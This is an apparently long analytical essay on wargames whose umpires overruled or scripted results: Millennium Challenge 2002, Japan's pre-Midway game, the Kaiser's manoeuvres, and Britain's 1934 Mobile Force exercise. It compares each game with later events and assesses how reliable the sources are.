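The evidence that Van Riper exploited the game is thin. He wrote that his computer had no connection to Blue's data or the control group's, and that filters removed Blue's true positions from the workstations he used to follow his own units. The organisers had vetted his weapons, and his small boats achieved so little that their seaworthiness hardly affects the result. Kernan was inconsistent about what Van Riper knew. He first said that Van Riper had not known about some of the limits on aircraft and shipping, then said a few minutes later that Van Riper "knew exactly" when Blue would have to do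 certain things.

Naval Gazing acknowledges weaknesses in its own case. It notes that the 752-page official report does not blame either computer fault for the loss of the fleet, and it considers Slade's version slightly less plausible than the others. A later addition to the post, more sympathetic to Van Riper, suggests that he wanted to draw attention to the navy's vulnerability near the coast and believed the organisers had promised him more freedom than their technology could support.

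### What the 36 hours can explain

The shortage of aircraft is a strong reason for continuing the exercise, especially as Congress had ordered the command to include live forces. "I had to do the forcible entry piece," Kernan told Zenko.

But the deadline only explains why the troops had to jump on time, not why Red's simulated air defences had to be silent during the jump. Those defences posed no real danger to the aircraft, so the paratroopers could have jumped while the computers recorded how many transports Red would have shot down. Some of the live troops on the ground would then have been dead in the simulation, but the control group could have revived them, as it had revived the ships, and kept both the live jump and the record of Red's hits.

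The deadline also explains only part of the scripting. Blue's transports were due to fly on the night of 30 July, but the control group was still scripting events on 9 August, when the enemy general died. Kernan explained such interventions more broadly by saying that the whole event was short of time. He admitted that the organisers had to "force the issue" to get Blue to mount a raid, because events were moving too slowly to produce one. They cared less about whether the commander won than about whether he could absorb new intelligence and plan an operation at short notice.

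Running the exercise with these changes was a fair way to test planning. But the command was also testing concepts that were supposed to defeat an enemy, and the changed exercise could not show whether they would.

### An experiment needs an enemy who can win

Kernan drew a valid distinction between an exercise, which measures today's troops against known doctrine and standards, and an experiment, which tests a hypothesis about the future. Cash drew another, between an opposing force, which fights the troops, and a red team, which attacks a concept from the day someone begins to write it. He thought Van Riper had confused the two. Cash had previously commanded the army's National Training Center in California. He explained that the opposing commander there may think freely but not act freely, because his job is to create the conditions in which visiting units train.

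These distinctions make the scripting harder to defend, because a test has to allow the hypothesis to fail. Cash made the same point: "I want the concept to fail. I work real hard to make it fail."

*Millennium Challenge 2002*, an article by an analyst at the command (Myers, 2002), gives the hypothesis. It held that the American force of 2007 could conduct rapid decisive operations "against a determined 2007 enemy" if an improved joint headquarters used operational net assessment and effects-based operations. An experimenter can properly fix many things in such a test, including the starting forces and the hours of play. But the determined enemy was part of the hypothesis, and the command needed to measure the speed and success of Blue's campaign. When the control group told Red's air defences to reveal themselves and then go silent, it removed the determined enemy from the test and decided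 part of the result.

Vice Admiral Martin Mayer, Kernan's deputy, argued that an event of this size needs some scripting or the organisers will "never be able to bring it all together". *How MC 02 played out from USJFCOM's perspective* accepts this argument and the decision to restore the fleet, but finds the official answers on chemical weapons unconvincing. It also argues that what Millennium Challenge is called settles very little, because someone still had to show that the interventions were necessary and that the event met its objectives despite them.

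Zenko takes the most forgiving view of the people involved. He thinks the shortcomings were inevitable, because Congress had demanded so much, the participants misunderstood one another's aims, and the lines of authority were unclear and kept shifting. Van Riper was a known sceptic who wanted to expose the concepts' flaws, while the command and the office of Donald Rumsfeld, the defence secretary, were determined to validate them. Many participants were preoccupied with preparing for real wars. Kernan later told Rumsfeld that anyone running such an event again had to give it adequate resources and be willing to cancel it if national priorities changed.

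Some failure was probably inevitable in an exercise with live troops, a fixed date and 42 linked models, but the command did not have to describe the result as validation.

### Restoring the fleet was reasonable, but scripting the campaign was not a test

Arguments about Millennium Challenge often treat the restored fleet and the scripted campaign as a single decision. Pace's argument justifies the first. Thousands of people had 19 days left, and the concepts covered much more than one morning at sea. Zenko reports that Blue's side applied the lessons of the first attack and fended off Red's later ones, which is what a reset should make possible. (The changing rules make this weak evidence about how well the fleet could defend itself.)

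The organisers recorded the loss badly, though. An umpire can restore a fleet openly by writing down what the enemy sank, announcing a reset and carrying on. The control group instead changed the result by ruling that Red had destroyed only four ships.

How much the later scripting matters depends on which idea was being tested. Some of the command's findings had little to do with what the enemy did, so scripting the air defences did not make them less useful. For example, during a flight from Norfolk to a command ship on the west coast, a system that cost about $500,000 kept Blue's commander in touch with more than 400 planners and commanders. He lost contact for only about 15 minutes, as he changed over to the ship.

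The standing joint force headquarters, a permanent team of 55 specialists ready to join a commander in a crisis, had some independent support as well. The army corps that was supposed to lead Blue left for Afghanistan in June, and a replacement took over with less than two weeks' notice. Kernan said the specialists helped the replacement do in days what had previously taken weeks or months. That is evidence of quick preparation, though not of good judgment. The exercise had also made preparation easier by giving every participant the same hardware and software.

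Effects-based operations and operational net assessment were different because both were about predicting and changing what an enemy would do. The most useful evidence for these concepts came from the days of freer play, when the staff missed the attack. Cash did report that Blue successfully identified certain influential supporters of the Red general, whom the designers had planted in the scenario as a test. He also said Blue had drained the general's finances and weakened his backing.

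Even these effects were partly assumed. Van Riper saw almost no sign of Blue's attempts to influence Red. The control group's staff told him afterwards that Blue had made many attempts, but that the messages had somehow never reached his team. Kernan acknowledged that such operations take longer to work than the exercise lasted, so the organisers had to judge whether they would have succeeded. When a reporter asked whether the new systems had ever let Blue act faster than Red could react, Cash gave a qualified yes and said that, in military terms, Blue had found this very difficult.

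### What the command claimed from the result

Kernan's recommendations were closer to this evidence than much of what his colleagues said. He sent forward two main concepts: the standing headquarters and the joint interagency coordination group, a team of civilian officials attached to a military commander. He held back two of the three ideas in the central hypothesis because he thought they were not ready: effects-based operations, which he otherwise considered sound, and operational net assessment, whose tools did not yet exist.

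Other officials were less restrained and, according to Zenko, told the press that all 11 major concepts had been validated. Pace said he absolutely believed that the exercise "was not rigged", and Mayer denied that anyone had manipulated the results.

Myers wrote a few months later that most participants had judged the exercise a success in determining whether American forces could conduct rapid decisive operations within the decade. But he reported that the force could not yet do so on the desired scale and that the command should revamp effects-based operations. He predicted that the force would be able to do so within the decade if the Pentagon adopted the recommendations, and he urged the services to start writing the ideas into doctrine. The exercise gave little support for that prediction, because after 29 July nobody had tried the whole method against an enemy who was free to resist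 it.

U.S. Joint Forces Command's *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report* calls the event the command's "most extensive and realistic assessment" of the concepts so far. "Extensive" is fair, but the report also admits that scripting had ensured Blue's victory, which is hard to reconcile with "realistic".

### Iraq in 2003 and the Strait of Hormuz in 2026

People have used later wars to judge the exercise, beginning with Iraq. Zenko writes that most participants had already noticed how closely the game resembled the invasion plan that American staffs were drafting that summer. *How MC 02 played out from USJFCOM's perspective* compares Van Riper's unexpected tactics with those that surprised American forces once the invasion began in 2003. Both sides can cite the war, because American forces took Baghdad in three weeks, which looked rapid and decisive, but then fought an insurgency for years.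 No fleet faced a massed missile attack, so the war did not test what happened in the exercise on the morning of 27 July.

The war with Iran that began on 28 February 2026 is a much closer match, with American warships facing coastal missiles, drones and small boats around the Strait of Hormuz. *The Price of Doubt* (Jackson, 2026), an essay by a lieutenant colonel in the US Marines, reports that Iran closed the strait on 4 March and that American ships with the Aegis air-defence system had a near-perfect record of interceptions. Yet after three months, ordinary commercial traffic was still below a tenth of its pre-war level.

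Traffic has since recovered, collapsed and partly recovered again. *Hormuz reopening gains momentum as tankers resume transit* (World Oil, 2026) reported that tankers began returning in mid-June under an agreement between the United States and Iran. The fighting and an American blockade of Iranian shipping then resumed. On 16 July only three commodity vessels crossed, compared with a daily average of 125 ships before the war (MarineLink, *US-Iran Attacks Escalation Chokes Hormuz Shipping*, 2026). A month later, *Hormuz traffic slows further after US threatens more economic pressure on Iran* (Saul, Stewart and Ali, 2026) described a near standstill after attacks on two more ships.

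By autumn ships were using the strait again, but it was still dangerous. Vessel traffic in mid-November was about 65 per cent below its pre-war level (Schuler, *Gulf Oil Exports Recover as Hormuz Shipping Struggles*, 2026). Tracking data show that tanker crossings rose that month even as attacks increased (Bloomberg, *Hormuz Tanker Traffic Rises This Month Even as Attacks Increase*, 2026). Oil exports have recovered more than shipping as a whole, perhaps partly because some oil can leave the region by pipeline. In November, Gulf oil exports were above 80 per cent of their pre-war level (Reuters, *Gulf Oil Exports Edge Down in November as Ship Attacks Stay*, 3 December 2026).

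The interceptions support the naval critics, since a fleet with working defences did not suffer the losses that Blue's did. But Jackson argues that sinking warships was not what closed the strait. Insurers and shipowners decide whether merchant ships sail, and they worry that one missile might get through and that the danger might not end. Neither Van Riper in his report nor the generals at their briefing mentioned insurers. Blue's first task in 2002 was to open the shipping lanes. If Jackson is right, the exercise could have left the fleet afloat and been played fairly to the end without addressing the main obstacle, which was the reluctance of insurers and shipowners.

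Viscovich (2026), a retired naval commander, is more critical of the navy in *The Iran War Highlights New Realities and Changing Paradigms*. He argues that Iran used unconventional tactics that the navy was unprepared to counter. He thinks destroyers costing $2.5 billion each are too valuable to risk as escorts in the Strait of Hormuz, and he describes carriers staying far out to sea, beyond the reach of Iran's drones and missiles. As Kernan said in his defence, the navy does prefer to fight from over the horizon, but ships escorting tankers through Hormuz must come close to land because the strait is only 21 nautical miles wide at its narrowest point.

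Both sides of the old argument can therefore cite the war as evidence, but it does not settle the question. The United States struck first in 2026, whereas Red struck first in the game, and weapons changed in the 24 years between them. A war also happens only once, and its result depends partly on luck. Heeded warnings complicate the comparison too. If a navy keeps its carriers out of the Gulf because it has learned to fear a massed missile attack, the attack will not happen, and the warning will look mistaken to anyone who counts only sunken ships.

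The dispute over Millennium Challenge is about what its organisers could properly conclude in August 2002. They could not learn from events they had scripted how Blue would have fared against an enemy free to choose its own actions, and that would still be true if Iran had sunk a carrier in 2026.

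## The Japanese navy's Midway game, May 1942

The evidence for the usual account of the Japanese navy's Midway game is weaker than the evidence for Millennium Challenge, and the decision to overrule the dice is easier to defend. In that account, the game predicted Japan's defeat at Midway. Two Japanese aircraft carriers were sunk by dice roll, an admiral overruled the result, and a month later the Americans sank the same two ships. *Improving Operational Wargaming* (Hanson 2016), a monograph for the US Army's staff college, treats this game and Millennium Challenge as the same kind of failure.

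### Four days aboard the Yamato

In the spring of 1942 Admiral Yamamoto Isoroku, commander of Japan's Combined Fleet, planned to seize Midway, a small American atoll in the central Pacific, and to destroy the American carriers when they came to defend it. An American air raid on Japan on 18 April silenced most of the plan's opponents. The last step before the emperor's approval was a wargame, which Yamamoto hosted on the battleship *Yamato* from 1 to 4 May. The Japanese side was Blue and the American side was Red.

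Rear Admiral Ugaki Matome, who presided over the game and was its chief umpire, was also chief of staff to Yamamoto, whose plan was being tested. The staffs sat apart and sent each other messages by runner, to simulate the difficulty of controlling a scattered fleet. Vice Admiral Nagumo Chuichi played himself, as commander of the carriers, but nobody now knows who played the Americans.

The plan assumed that the American fleet would be at Pearl Harbor, would not leave until the attack on Midway began, and would then need three days to arrive. Most players had barely had time to read the plan, and many thought it too complicated, but few said so. Nagumo had opposed the operation from the start, but he kept quiet because Yamamoto had already criticised him for timidity after Pearl Harbor. Nagumo said privately that he would rather die at Midway than "be branded a coward".

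The emperor approved the plan on 5 May, the day after the game ended, so the staff could hardly have made a serious change whatever the game had shown.

### Nine hits, then three

During the game Red sent bombers from the airfield on Midway against the Japanese carriers, whose own aircraft were away attacking the island. Lieutenant Commander Okumiya Masatake, an umpire, threw the dice and ruled that the bombers had scored nine hits, enough to sink the *Kaga* and Nagumo's flagship, the *Akagi*. Ugaki cut the hits to three. The *Kaga* still sank, but the *Akagi* stayed afloat.

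According to the Naval War College Museum's *You Sank My Aircraft Carrier!*, the *Kaga* was back in the fleet when the players later moved on to the next planned operation, against New Caledonia and Fiji. Hanson says the *Akagi* returned, but that must be a mistake, since by his own account the *Akagi* had never sunk.

Ugaki's two decisions should be judged separately, because cutting the hits changed the result of the Midway game itself, while bringing back the *Kaga* was a reset. The reset can be defended on the same grounds as restoring the American fleet in 2002, and it had the same drawback.

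The game's apparent accuracy in sinking the *Akagi* and the *Kaga*, both later lost in the battle, could have been chance. The plan called for six carriers, of which four eventually sailed, and all four were lost. Of the 15 possible pairs among the original six, six contain only ships that were lost, so an umpire who picked two carriers at random would have had a 40 per cent chance of choosing two that later sank.

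### Fuchida, Okumiya and their book

No record of the game survived the war. The museum's curator, Rob Doane, writes that the story depends on a single eyewitness, Fuchida Mitsuo, who had led the air attack on Pearl Harbor and commanded the *Akagi*'s air group. Fuchida told it in *Midway: The Battle That Doomed Japan*, which he co-wrote in 1951 for Japanese readers disillusioned with their wartime leaders. In the book's account of the game, the invasions of Midway and the Aleutians and the later attacks on Johnston Island and Hawaii all succeed without difficulty, largely because of Ugaki's "highhanded conduct" in setting aside the umpires' rulings.

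Fuchida was an unreliable witness on other matters. He falsely claimed to have attended the Japanese surrender on the USS *Missouri*. He also wrote that when the American dive-bombers arrived at Midway, the Japanese carriers had a counter-attack lined up on deck and were minutes from launching it. Parshall, Dickson and Tully (2001), in *Doctrine Matters*, checked this account against the carriers' flight logs. Preparing a strike on deck took about 40 minutes, and no aircraft could land during that time. The *Akagi* landed fighters at 10.10 and was bombed at about 10.25, so there can't have been many attack planes on deck. Japan's official history also places the attack planes in the hangars.

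The case against Fuchida has had critics. Parshall (2010), in *Reflecting on Fuchida*, accused him of "three whoppers". Bennett (2013) replied that Parshall had set out to "bury Fuchida" and that the work was unsound. Polmar (2017), in *Direct from Genda*, sided with Bennett and quoted a 1965 letter from Genda Minoru, Nagumo's air operations officer, about whether Fuchida had pressed for another strike on Pearl Harbor. Genda remembered no heated discussion but allowed that Fuchida might have given an opinion. The letter does not support the story of the crowded flight decks.

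On the wargame, however, Fuchida had better support than the museum acknowledges. His co-author was Okumiya, the umpire who, according to Hanson, ruled the nine hits. Both men were in the room. They are not independent witnesses, since they wrote one book with one argument, and Okumiya was describing a superior who had overruled him. But they also credit Ugaki with a sensible warning about American carriers, which they could have left out if they had only wanted to blacken his name.

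Ugaki therefore probably reduced the hits. His motive is less certain. Fuchida thought Ugaki wanted the game to confirm the plan, and the museum adds that Ugaki did not believe the Americans would be so aggressive, but neither explanation comes from Ugaki himself.

### Whether the bombers could have hit anything

The real battle gave Ugaki's ruling some support. American B-17s from Midway found the carriers, much as Red's bombers had in the game, and bombed them from high altitude. In his overview *Battle of Midway*, Cox (2017), the director of the US Navy's history office, counts more than 320 bombs dropped by B-17s on Japanese ships during the battle, none of which hit. A ship at speed could turn while the bombs were still falling. Torpedo planes and dive-bombers from the island attacked the carriers that morning and also failed to hit them.

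Even the three hits allowed to Red were more than high-level bombing achieved in the actual battle. An umpire who believed that the dice table overrated this kind of bombing had good reason to overrule the result.

If Ugaki doubted the table's bombing accuracy, he could fairly have corrected the table, applied the correction to both sides and recorded the reason. According to Fuchida, Ugaki intervened often, and the results kept favouring the plan. Doubts about accuracy could justify one such intervention, but not a whole series of them.

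A count of hits also leaves out the main effect of the raids. As Cox describes it, two and a half hours of scattered American attacks, from the island and then from the carriers, forced the Japanese ships to keep swerving and to keep launching and landing fighters, which left no time to prepare a strike on deck. The bombers from Midway helped to defeat Nagumo without hitting his ships, and the game would not have prepared him for that whether the ruling was nine hits or three.

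### The attack that an umpire called impossible

Cox gives a more dramatic version of the game, in which the officer playing the Americans did "exactly what Nimitz did". In the real battle, the American admiral Chester Nimitz had carriers waiting north-east of Midway. The game's results were close to those of the battle, but an umpire ruled the moves "impossible" and the Japanese losses "were resurrected". Cox gives no specific source for this.

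Hanson's citations help explain where it came from. He describes two separate rulings. The first is Ugaki's reduction of the nine hits, which Hanson takes from Fuchida and Okumiya. In the second, Red's carriers arrived much earlier than expected and attacked Nagumo's exposed flank, badly damaging his ships. An umpire declared this impossible, moved Red's carriers away and had the turn replayed, despite tearful protests from the Red player. Hanson's sources for the second ruling are *Shattered Sword*, Jonathan Parshall and Anthony Tully's 2005 history of the battle, and an essay by Masataka Chihaya, a former Japanese naval officer.

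Cox seems to have combined the two, because in Fuchida's account bombers from the island, not Red's carriers, sank the ship that was later returned to the game. A member of an online military discussion group had already combined them in January 1991, writing that Red's carriers had sunk two Japanese carriers from a position north-west of Midway and that the referees had then refloated both. Galarneau (1991), in *Japanese Midway Wargame*, replied by copying out the relevant pages of Peter Perla's book *The Art of Wargaming*, in which the attackers are land-based bombers.

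The museum's version is better supported because it goes back to a book by the umpire who threw the dice. The "impossible" ruling may still have happened. Parshall and Tully, who did much to discredit Fuchida, accept it and call the whole game "four days of scripted silliness". But Hanson does not trace it to Fuchida and Okumiya, who would have had good reason to use such a story against Ugaki. In the passage Perla quotes from their book, somebody asks about a flank attack by American carriers, but Red does not make one.

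If an umpire did make the ruling, it was worse than the one about the bombers, although he could have defended it from the planning papers. They placed the American fleet at Pearl Harbor, three days' sailing from Midway, so Red's carriers could not have been on Nagumo's flank that early. But whether the Americans would wait in harbour was one of the things the game most needed to test. The officers at the table could have tested it by letting Red sail early, without having to guess that American codebreakers were reading Japanese naval messages.

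### A wrong result and a valid warning

Perla thinks most writers on the game have focused on the wrong failure. In his view, changing a few die rolls did little harm, but "ignoring the questions and issues raised by the play" was harmful. The most important question was what Nagumo would do if American carriers appeared on his flank while his aircraft were attacking Midway. According to Fuchida and Okumiya, Ugaki himself said the fleet must give this more thought.

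In the game, enemy aircraft reached the Japanese carriers while much of their striking power was elsewhere. This followed from the plan, which gave the same carriers two jobs, attacking an island and fighting a fleet. The number of hits depended on the bombers' accuracy, but the problem with the plan would have remained even if Ugaki had reduced the hits to zero. On 4 June the high-level bombers missed, but dive-bombers from two American carriers fatally damaged three of Nagumo's carriers in a single attack.

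Perla's "ignoring" is slightly too strong, because the question led to an order. Hanson reports that Yamamoto asked the players the question at the end of the game. Genda answered with a stock phrase, "Gaishu Isshoku!", literally "one touch of an armoured sleeve" and roughly "We'll wipe them out!" Yamamoto was not satisfied and told Nagumo to keep half of his level bombers in reserve, armed with torpedoes, in case American carriers turned up early.

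The order was only verbal, and nobody played it out. On the morning of the battle, Nagumo began rearming his reserve for a second strike on Midway before he knew that American carriers were nearby. Some historians regard this as the largest single cause of the defeat.

Obeying the order might not have saved Nagumo, though. Parshall and colleagues show that he also needed about 45 minutes of clear deck to line up and launch the reserve, and the American attacks kept forcing him to use his decks for fighters. Having torpedoes already loaded would have shortened the work in the hangars but would not have cleared the decks. Another turn of the game, with Red's carriers on the flank and an umpire timing each launch and landing, might have exposed the problem. A speaker at a Hoover Institution event described the pre-Midway gaming as carrying out the operation first and then asking whether anything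 could go wrong. That method can work if the players go back and test their answers, but here they accepted the order without testing it.

The game raised a second practical worry, though its effect on the battle is less certain. Nagumo's chief of staff, Kusaka, feared that the carriers' radios were too weak to pick up distant American signals. Yamamoto rejected two proposals to move the *Yamato* so that it could relay them. During the voyage he received intelligence that American carriers might be at sea, but he did not pass it on because he assumed that Nagumo had heard it too. The historian Dallas Isom considers this one of the great Japanese blunders. Parshall and Tully disagree, arguing that the carriers could receive such messages perfectly well.

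### Other games that changed Japanese plans

In September 1941 the navy had taken an unwelcome result seriously when it gamed the attack on Pearl Harbor. Captain Ogawa Kanji, who had been a naval attaché in Washington and had watched the Americans practise defending the base, led Red. His patrols found the Japanese fleet, and Red broke up both waves of the attack and sank two carriers, the same loss that Okumiya's dice roll produced in the Midway game eight months later. The planners let the result stand and changed the plan. They moved the approach to the north, added a fast run in darkness before the launch, and played again. The new plan succeeded, with the loss of one carrier and 50 aircraft.

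In early 1942 Ugaki favoured an offensive against the British in India. A wargame of the plan in February went badly, raising worries about finding the enemy fleet and about attack from the air, and the navy soon dropped the idea. A general contempt for wargames therefore does not easily explain his conduct in May. The India game examined one of several options, whereas by May his commander had committed himself to Midway and the emperor's approval was days away.

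On 7 and 8 May, just after the players had left the *Yamato*, American carrier aircraft sank the small carrier *Shoho* and badly damaged the *Shokaku* with three bombs in the Battle of the Coral Sea. The *Zuikaku* was unharmed but lost too many of its aircraft to fight. The staff had planned and gamed the Midway operation with six carriers, but the *Shokaku* and *Zuikaku* were now unavailable, and the Americans had shown that dive-bombers could badly damage the other four. On 25 May officers met on the *Yamato* for a second, shorter game. Admiral Takagi Takeo, who had commanded at the Coral Sea, gave them a detailed report of the battle. Hanson finds no sign that anyone reconsidered the plan, and Nagumo sailed with the four remaining carriers.

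## Field manoeuvres in Germany before 1914 and in Britain in 1934

Yamamoto's chief of staff umpired the game that tested Yamamoto's plan for Midway. The German army had a more awkward version of the same problem before 1914, because the emperor often commanded one side at its biggest manoeuvres. In a British exercise of September 1934, by contrast, the director made things hard for the new armoured force being tested, and the force failed.

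### A side that could not lose

Each year the German army held imperial manoeuvres, in which several army corps fought a mock campaign for a few days while foreign officers watched. Wilhelm II, who became Kaiser in 1888, liked to command one side himself and finish with a massed cavalry charge, and he won, as everyone expected.

The Kaiser's side could win field manoeuvres reliably without a script. Soldiers on manoeuvres fire blanks, so a cavalry charge against infantry with magazine rifles succeeds unless an umpire rules that the rifles would have stopped it. The umpires were serving officers, and the Kaiser had the final say over senior appointments. He also took part in the General Staff's indoor wargames, where the armies he led won just as reliably.

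Alfred von Schlieffen, chief of the General Staff from 1891 to the end of 1905, put up with the Kaiser's victories in manoeuvres. He reportedly believed that the Kaiser had to win if he took part, since a monarch could not lose to one of his own generals. He also had the example of his predecessor, Alfred von Waldersee, who had criticised the Kaiser's generalship after the manoeuvres of 1890 and lost his post a few months later, although the two men had quarrelled about other things as well.

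Schlieffen could tolerate a cavalry charge in front of the foreign guests because he lost little information that he needed. He did much of his serious testing elsewhere, for instance on staff rides, where officers toured the ground and worked through a campaign without troops.

The fixed result did more harm to the generals opposing the Kaiser, because a corps commander who was bound to lose could not find out whether his decisions had been good. The Kaiser learned nothing either, and he would be the army's supreme commander in a war.

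### Moltke's condition

By his own account, Helmuth von Moltke the Younger complained to the Kaiser about the wargames and manoeuvres in January 1905, before he agreed to succeed Schlieffen as chief of the General Staff. He said that the Kaiser's armies regularly surrounded hundreds of thousands of enemy troops within a few days in the wargames, and that this gave a false idea of war. He also complained that the Kaiser's interventions in the manoeuvres took the initiative away from the generals. Wilhelm answered that he had not known the two sides were fighting on unequal terms. Moltke agreed to take the job only if the Kaiser stopped interfering, and he became chief on 1 January 1906.

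Moltke told the story in a letter to his wife. She published it in 1922, after his death, when many Germans blamed him for the defeat on the Marne in 1914. A private letter from the time is better evidence than a memoir, but Moltke is the only witness to the conversation, and his account is favourable to him.

The Kaiser's surprise may have been genuine. If so, his staff had arranged favourable umpiring without being asked, and so smoothly that he thought the victories were his own work.

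The historian Annika Mombauer, who wrote the standard modern study of Moltke, accepts the account and credits him with making the manoeuvres more realistic. Commanders had more freedom to make their own decisions, and the manoeuvres no longer had great cavalry finales.

The break was probably less clean than that. Wilhelm apparently still led the charge that ended the manoeuvres of 1906, Moltke's first year in office. Taranaki Herald's *The German Manoeuvres* (1908), a cable from Berlin printed in New Zealand, reported that the Kaiser had held supreme command, "first with the Reds, next with the Blues", and that his side had always won. Bush Advocate's *German Military Manoevures* (1908), another version of the cable, gives the same facts but attributes the victories to artillery that mowed down the enemy at under 1,000 yards.

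Both papers printed the same cable, so they count as one source, and a very brief one. "Supreme command" might only mean that the Kaiser was the formal director and rode with each side in turn. But Moltke had objected to exactly this pattern, in which a side always won when the Kaiser joined it. Either the Kaiser had returned to his old habits by 1908, or the correspondent was repeating what everyone already believed about him.

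The bargain rested on Wilhelm's personal promise to restrict his own behaviour. If he broke it, Moltke could only protest or resign.

### British tanks before 1934

By 1934 the British army had been experimenting with armoured forces for years, and the tanks had done well. George Lindsay had commanded armoured cars in Iraq and then taught at the Royal Tank Corps' central school. He was among the officers who persuaded the General Staff to create an experimental mechanised force in 1927. John Burnett-Stuart, then commanding the 3rd Division, directed the force's exercises on Salisbury Plain.

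On 14 September 1927 a small armoured force went round an opposing infantry force, attacked it from behind and ended the exercise early. Two days later the experimental force started 40 miles from Burnett-Stuart's division and attacked its flank with aircraft and artillery support.

In the 1928 exercises, commanders noticed that infantrymen became sluggish and demoralised once they moved beyond the protection of their anti-tank weapons, and some units failed to reach their objectives. That November the chief of the Imperial General Staff, Field Marshal Sir George Milne, broke up the experimental force, officially to make room for new experiments. Some historians, including Harold Winton, who wrote a study of Burnett-Stuart and British armoured doctrine, think Milne really wanted to restore morale in the infantry and cavalry and quieten their supporters. If they are right, concern for the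 older arms was shaping tank policy six years before the Mobile Force took the field.

Tank units reassembled as a brigade in 1931 under Charles Broad. He reduced his orders to one- or two-letter codes, which crews could pass by flag, telegraph or crackling radio. The Times' correspondent thought the tanks seemed to move independently yet follow "a single design".

### The raid of September 1934

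Lindsay, who had been a major-general for two months, then put together an improvised armoured division, the Mobile Force, for an exercise from 18 to 21 September 1934. It combined the tank brigade, commanded by Percy Hobart, with motorised infantry, two squadrons of armoured cars, artillery, anti-aircraft guns, signals and supply units. With about 240 tanks and 760 other vehicles, it was the largest fully mechanised force that any army had yet assembled.

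Burnett-Stuart, who had taken over Southern Command that year, designed and directed the exercise. The Mobile Force had to get past a conventional force, cross a canal line and raid the enemy's rear area. As the formation on trial, it was Blue.

Early in the raid, enemy aircraft found the long columns, and the umpires ruled that air attacks had destroyed a large part of them. The rest withdrew without reaching the objective.

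Basil Liddell Hart, a military journalist who had campaigned for tanks since the early 1920s, thought the exercise unfair. He complained that the scheme gave the tanks a restricted area and a tight timetable, when their main advantage was the freedom to go a long way round, and that the umpires were too quick to rule against them. He also reported that Burnett-Stuart wanted to encourage the infantry and cavalry after tanks had beaten them for several years.

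### How far to trust Liddell Hart

Much of the case that the exercise was loaded depends on Liddell Hart's word, though the evidence that the raid failed does not. He was a partisan in the dispute and a friend of the tank officers. The Spectator (1965) described his memoirs as partly the story of "his running quarrel with the Establishment" between the wars. In *The British Cavalry 1920-1940*, Gary Evans (2011) finds that Liddell Hart often ignored evidence against his opinions or took facts out of context. For example, he blamed the cavalry for the shipping space that forage had taken up in the First World War, although the whole army had relied on horses for transport.

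His specific complaints about the area, the timetable and the umpires therefore need caution. The motive is easier to believe, because Milne's decision in 1928 shows that senior officers did worry about the morale of the older arms. Burnett-Stuart had watched armour run through his own division, so he had more reason than most to know about it. Burnett-Stuart's remarks to his officers at the time would be better evidence than Liddell Hart's later writing. His surviving papers include notes on training conferences from 1934 to 1938, according to Archives Hub's *BURNETT-STUART, Gen Sir John Theodosius (1875-1958)*.

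Historians who use a wider range of sources divide the blame differently. Winton portrays Burnett-Stuart as a supporter of mechanisation, which makes it hard to see the exercise as a trap set by a reactionary, but he regards its design as a serious handicap for Lindsay. J. P. Harris, who wrote Lindsay's entry in the *Oxford Dictionary of National Biography*, puts more weight on problems within the force, and attributes the poor result partly to a bitter personal dispute between Lindsay and Hobart. The two explanations are compatible, because either the difficulty of the task or the division's improvised headquarters and two quarrelling commanders might have been enough to cause the failure.

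### Were the umpires wrong about the aircraft?

The ruling on air attack decided the raid, and it had some merit. A thousand vehicles driving 50 yards apart on a single road would form a column about 28 miles long. Lindsay could use several roads, but he could not hide a force of that size in daylight, and an umpire who let it pass unharmed would have made it seem less vulnerable than it was.

The exercise gave good evidence that aircraft would find such a column, but it did little to show how much of it they would destroy. Umpires in 1934 had little information for estimating how many vehicles would be hit, and the bombers' results at Midway eight years later showed how wrong a reasonable estimate could be. A lorry on a road cannot swerve like a ship, but it is also a much smaller target.

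The tanks might have done better without so many lorries. Evening Star's *Tanks Come Home* (1934) follows the tank brigade through a 42-hour exercise of its own. The brigade left its hiding place just after nine in the evening in two columns, which went north and west and met at a new hiding place just north of Salisbury. The whole brigade was under cover by midnight, set off again at half past one, and had reached Tilshead by three. It covered between 20 and 30 miles that night. Moving in the dark and hiding by day was a possible defence against air attack, but a much harder one for a force with 760 vehicles besides its tanks. The army drew a similar lesson, and its 1935 manoeuvres confirmed that a mobile force should keep its supporting units small.

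Burnett-Stuart had a legitimate reason to consider morale in a training exercise. Infantrymen who believe that tanks always win may stop trying to beat them, and a well-planned success can show them that tanks can be beaten. But the same four days were also the first trial of an armoured division. If he did tilt the conditions to encourage the infantry, he could have run the raid again without the restrictions, or made sure that anyone who cited the result knew about them.

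### Lindsay's career and the delayed armoured division

Lindsay suffered most directly from the failure. Harris writes that it cut him off from the debate about armoured warfare, in which he had been a leading figure for a decade. In 1935 the army sent him to Calcutta to command a district in eastern India, where he stayed until he retired in 1939. He returned briefly during the war to command a newly formed Scottish infantry division.

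The effect on British armour is harder to establish. In older accounts, army leaders took the failure as proof that an independent armoured force was impractical. General Sir Archibald Montgomery-Massingberd, who had succeeded Milne, dispersed the Mobile Force almost at once, and in the next year's manoeuvres tanks worked with infantry and mechanised cavalry instead. But Lindsay's division had been temporary, so its dispersal is weak evidence of what the General Staff had concluded. Harris argues that Montgomery-Massingberd wanted a permanent mobile division and began planning one that autumn.

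A press report from September 1935 supports Harris. United Press Association's *Mechanised Units* noted that Britain had no permanent mechanised formation apart from the tank brigade, while France already had mechanised cavalry divisions. But it also said the Army Council was working towards mobile divisions of tanks, mechanised cavalry and artillery. The army formed its Mobile Division in November 1937, three years after Lindsay's raid, and renamed it the 1st Armoured Division in 1939. Its first commander was Alan Brooke, an artilleryman.

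Historians still disagree about whether building the new division around the cavalry was a mistake. Evans concludes that the cavalry neither held back nor advanced mechanisation, and that the main obstacles were often beyond the army's control. Searle (2023), in *Reactionaries or Realists?*, disagrees with this more forgiving school of historians and argues that mechanising the cavalry delayed the creation of a balanced armoured force. On Searle's view, the choice of who manned the tanks mattered a great deal, and a success for Lindsay in 1934 might have strengthened the case for choosing the Royal Tank Corps.

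Even so, one exercise can have been only a small cause of the poor state of British armour in 1940. In July 1934, two months before the raid, the government had approved an expansion of the Royal Air Force, which was competing with the army for money. During the Abyssinian crisis of 1935, the army sent most of the tank brigade's newer equipment to the Mediterranean. By the 1936 exercises, the army was using trucks in place of light tanks, and some units had gone back to visual signals because they had too few radios.

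## Mock attacks on American nuclear sites

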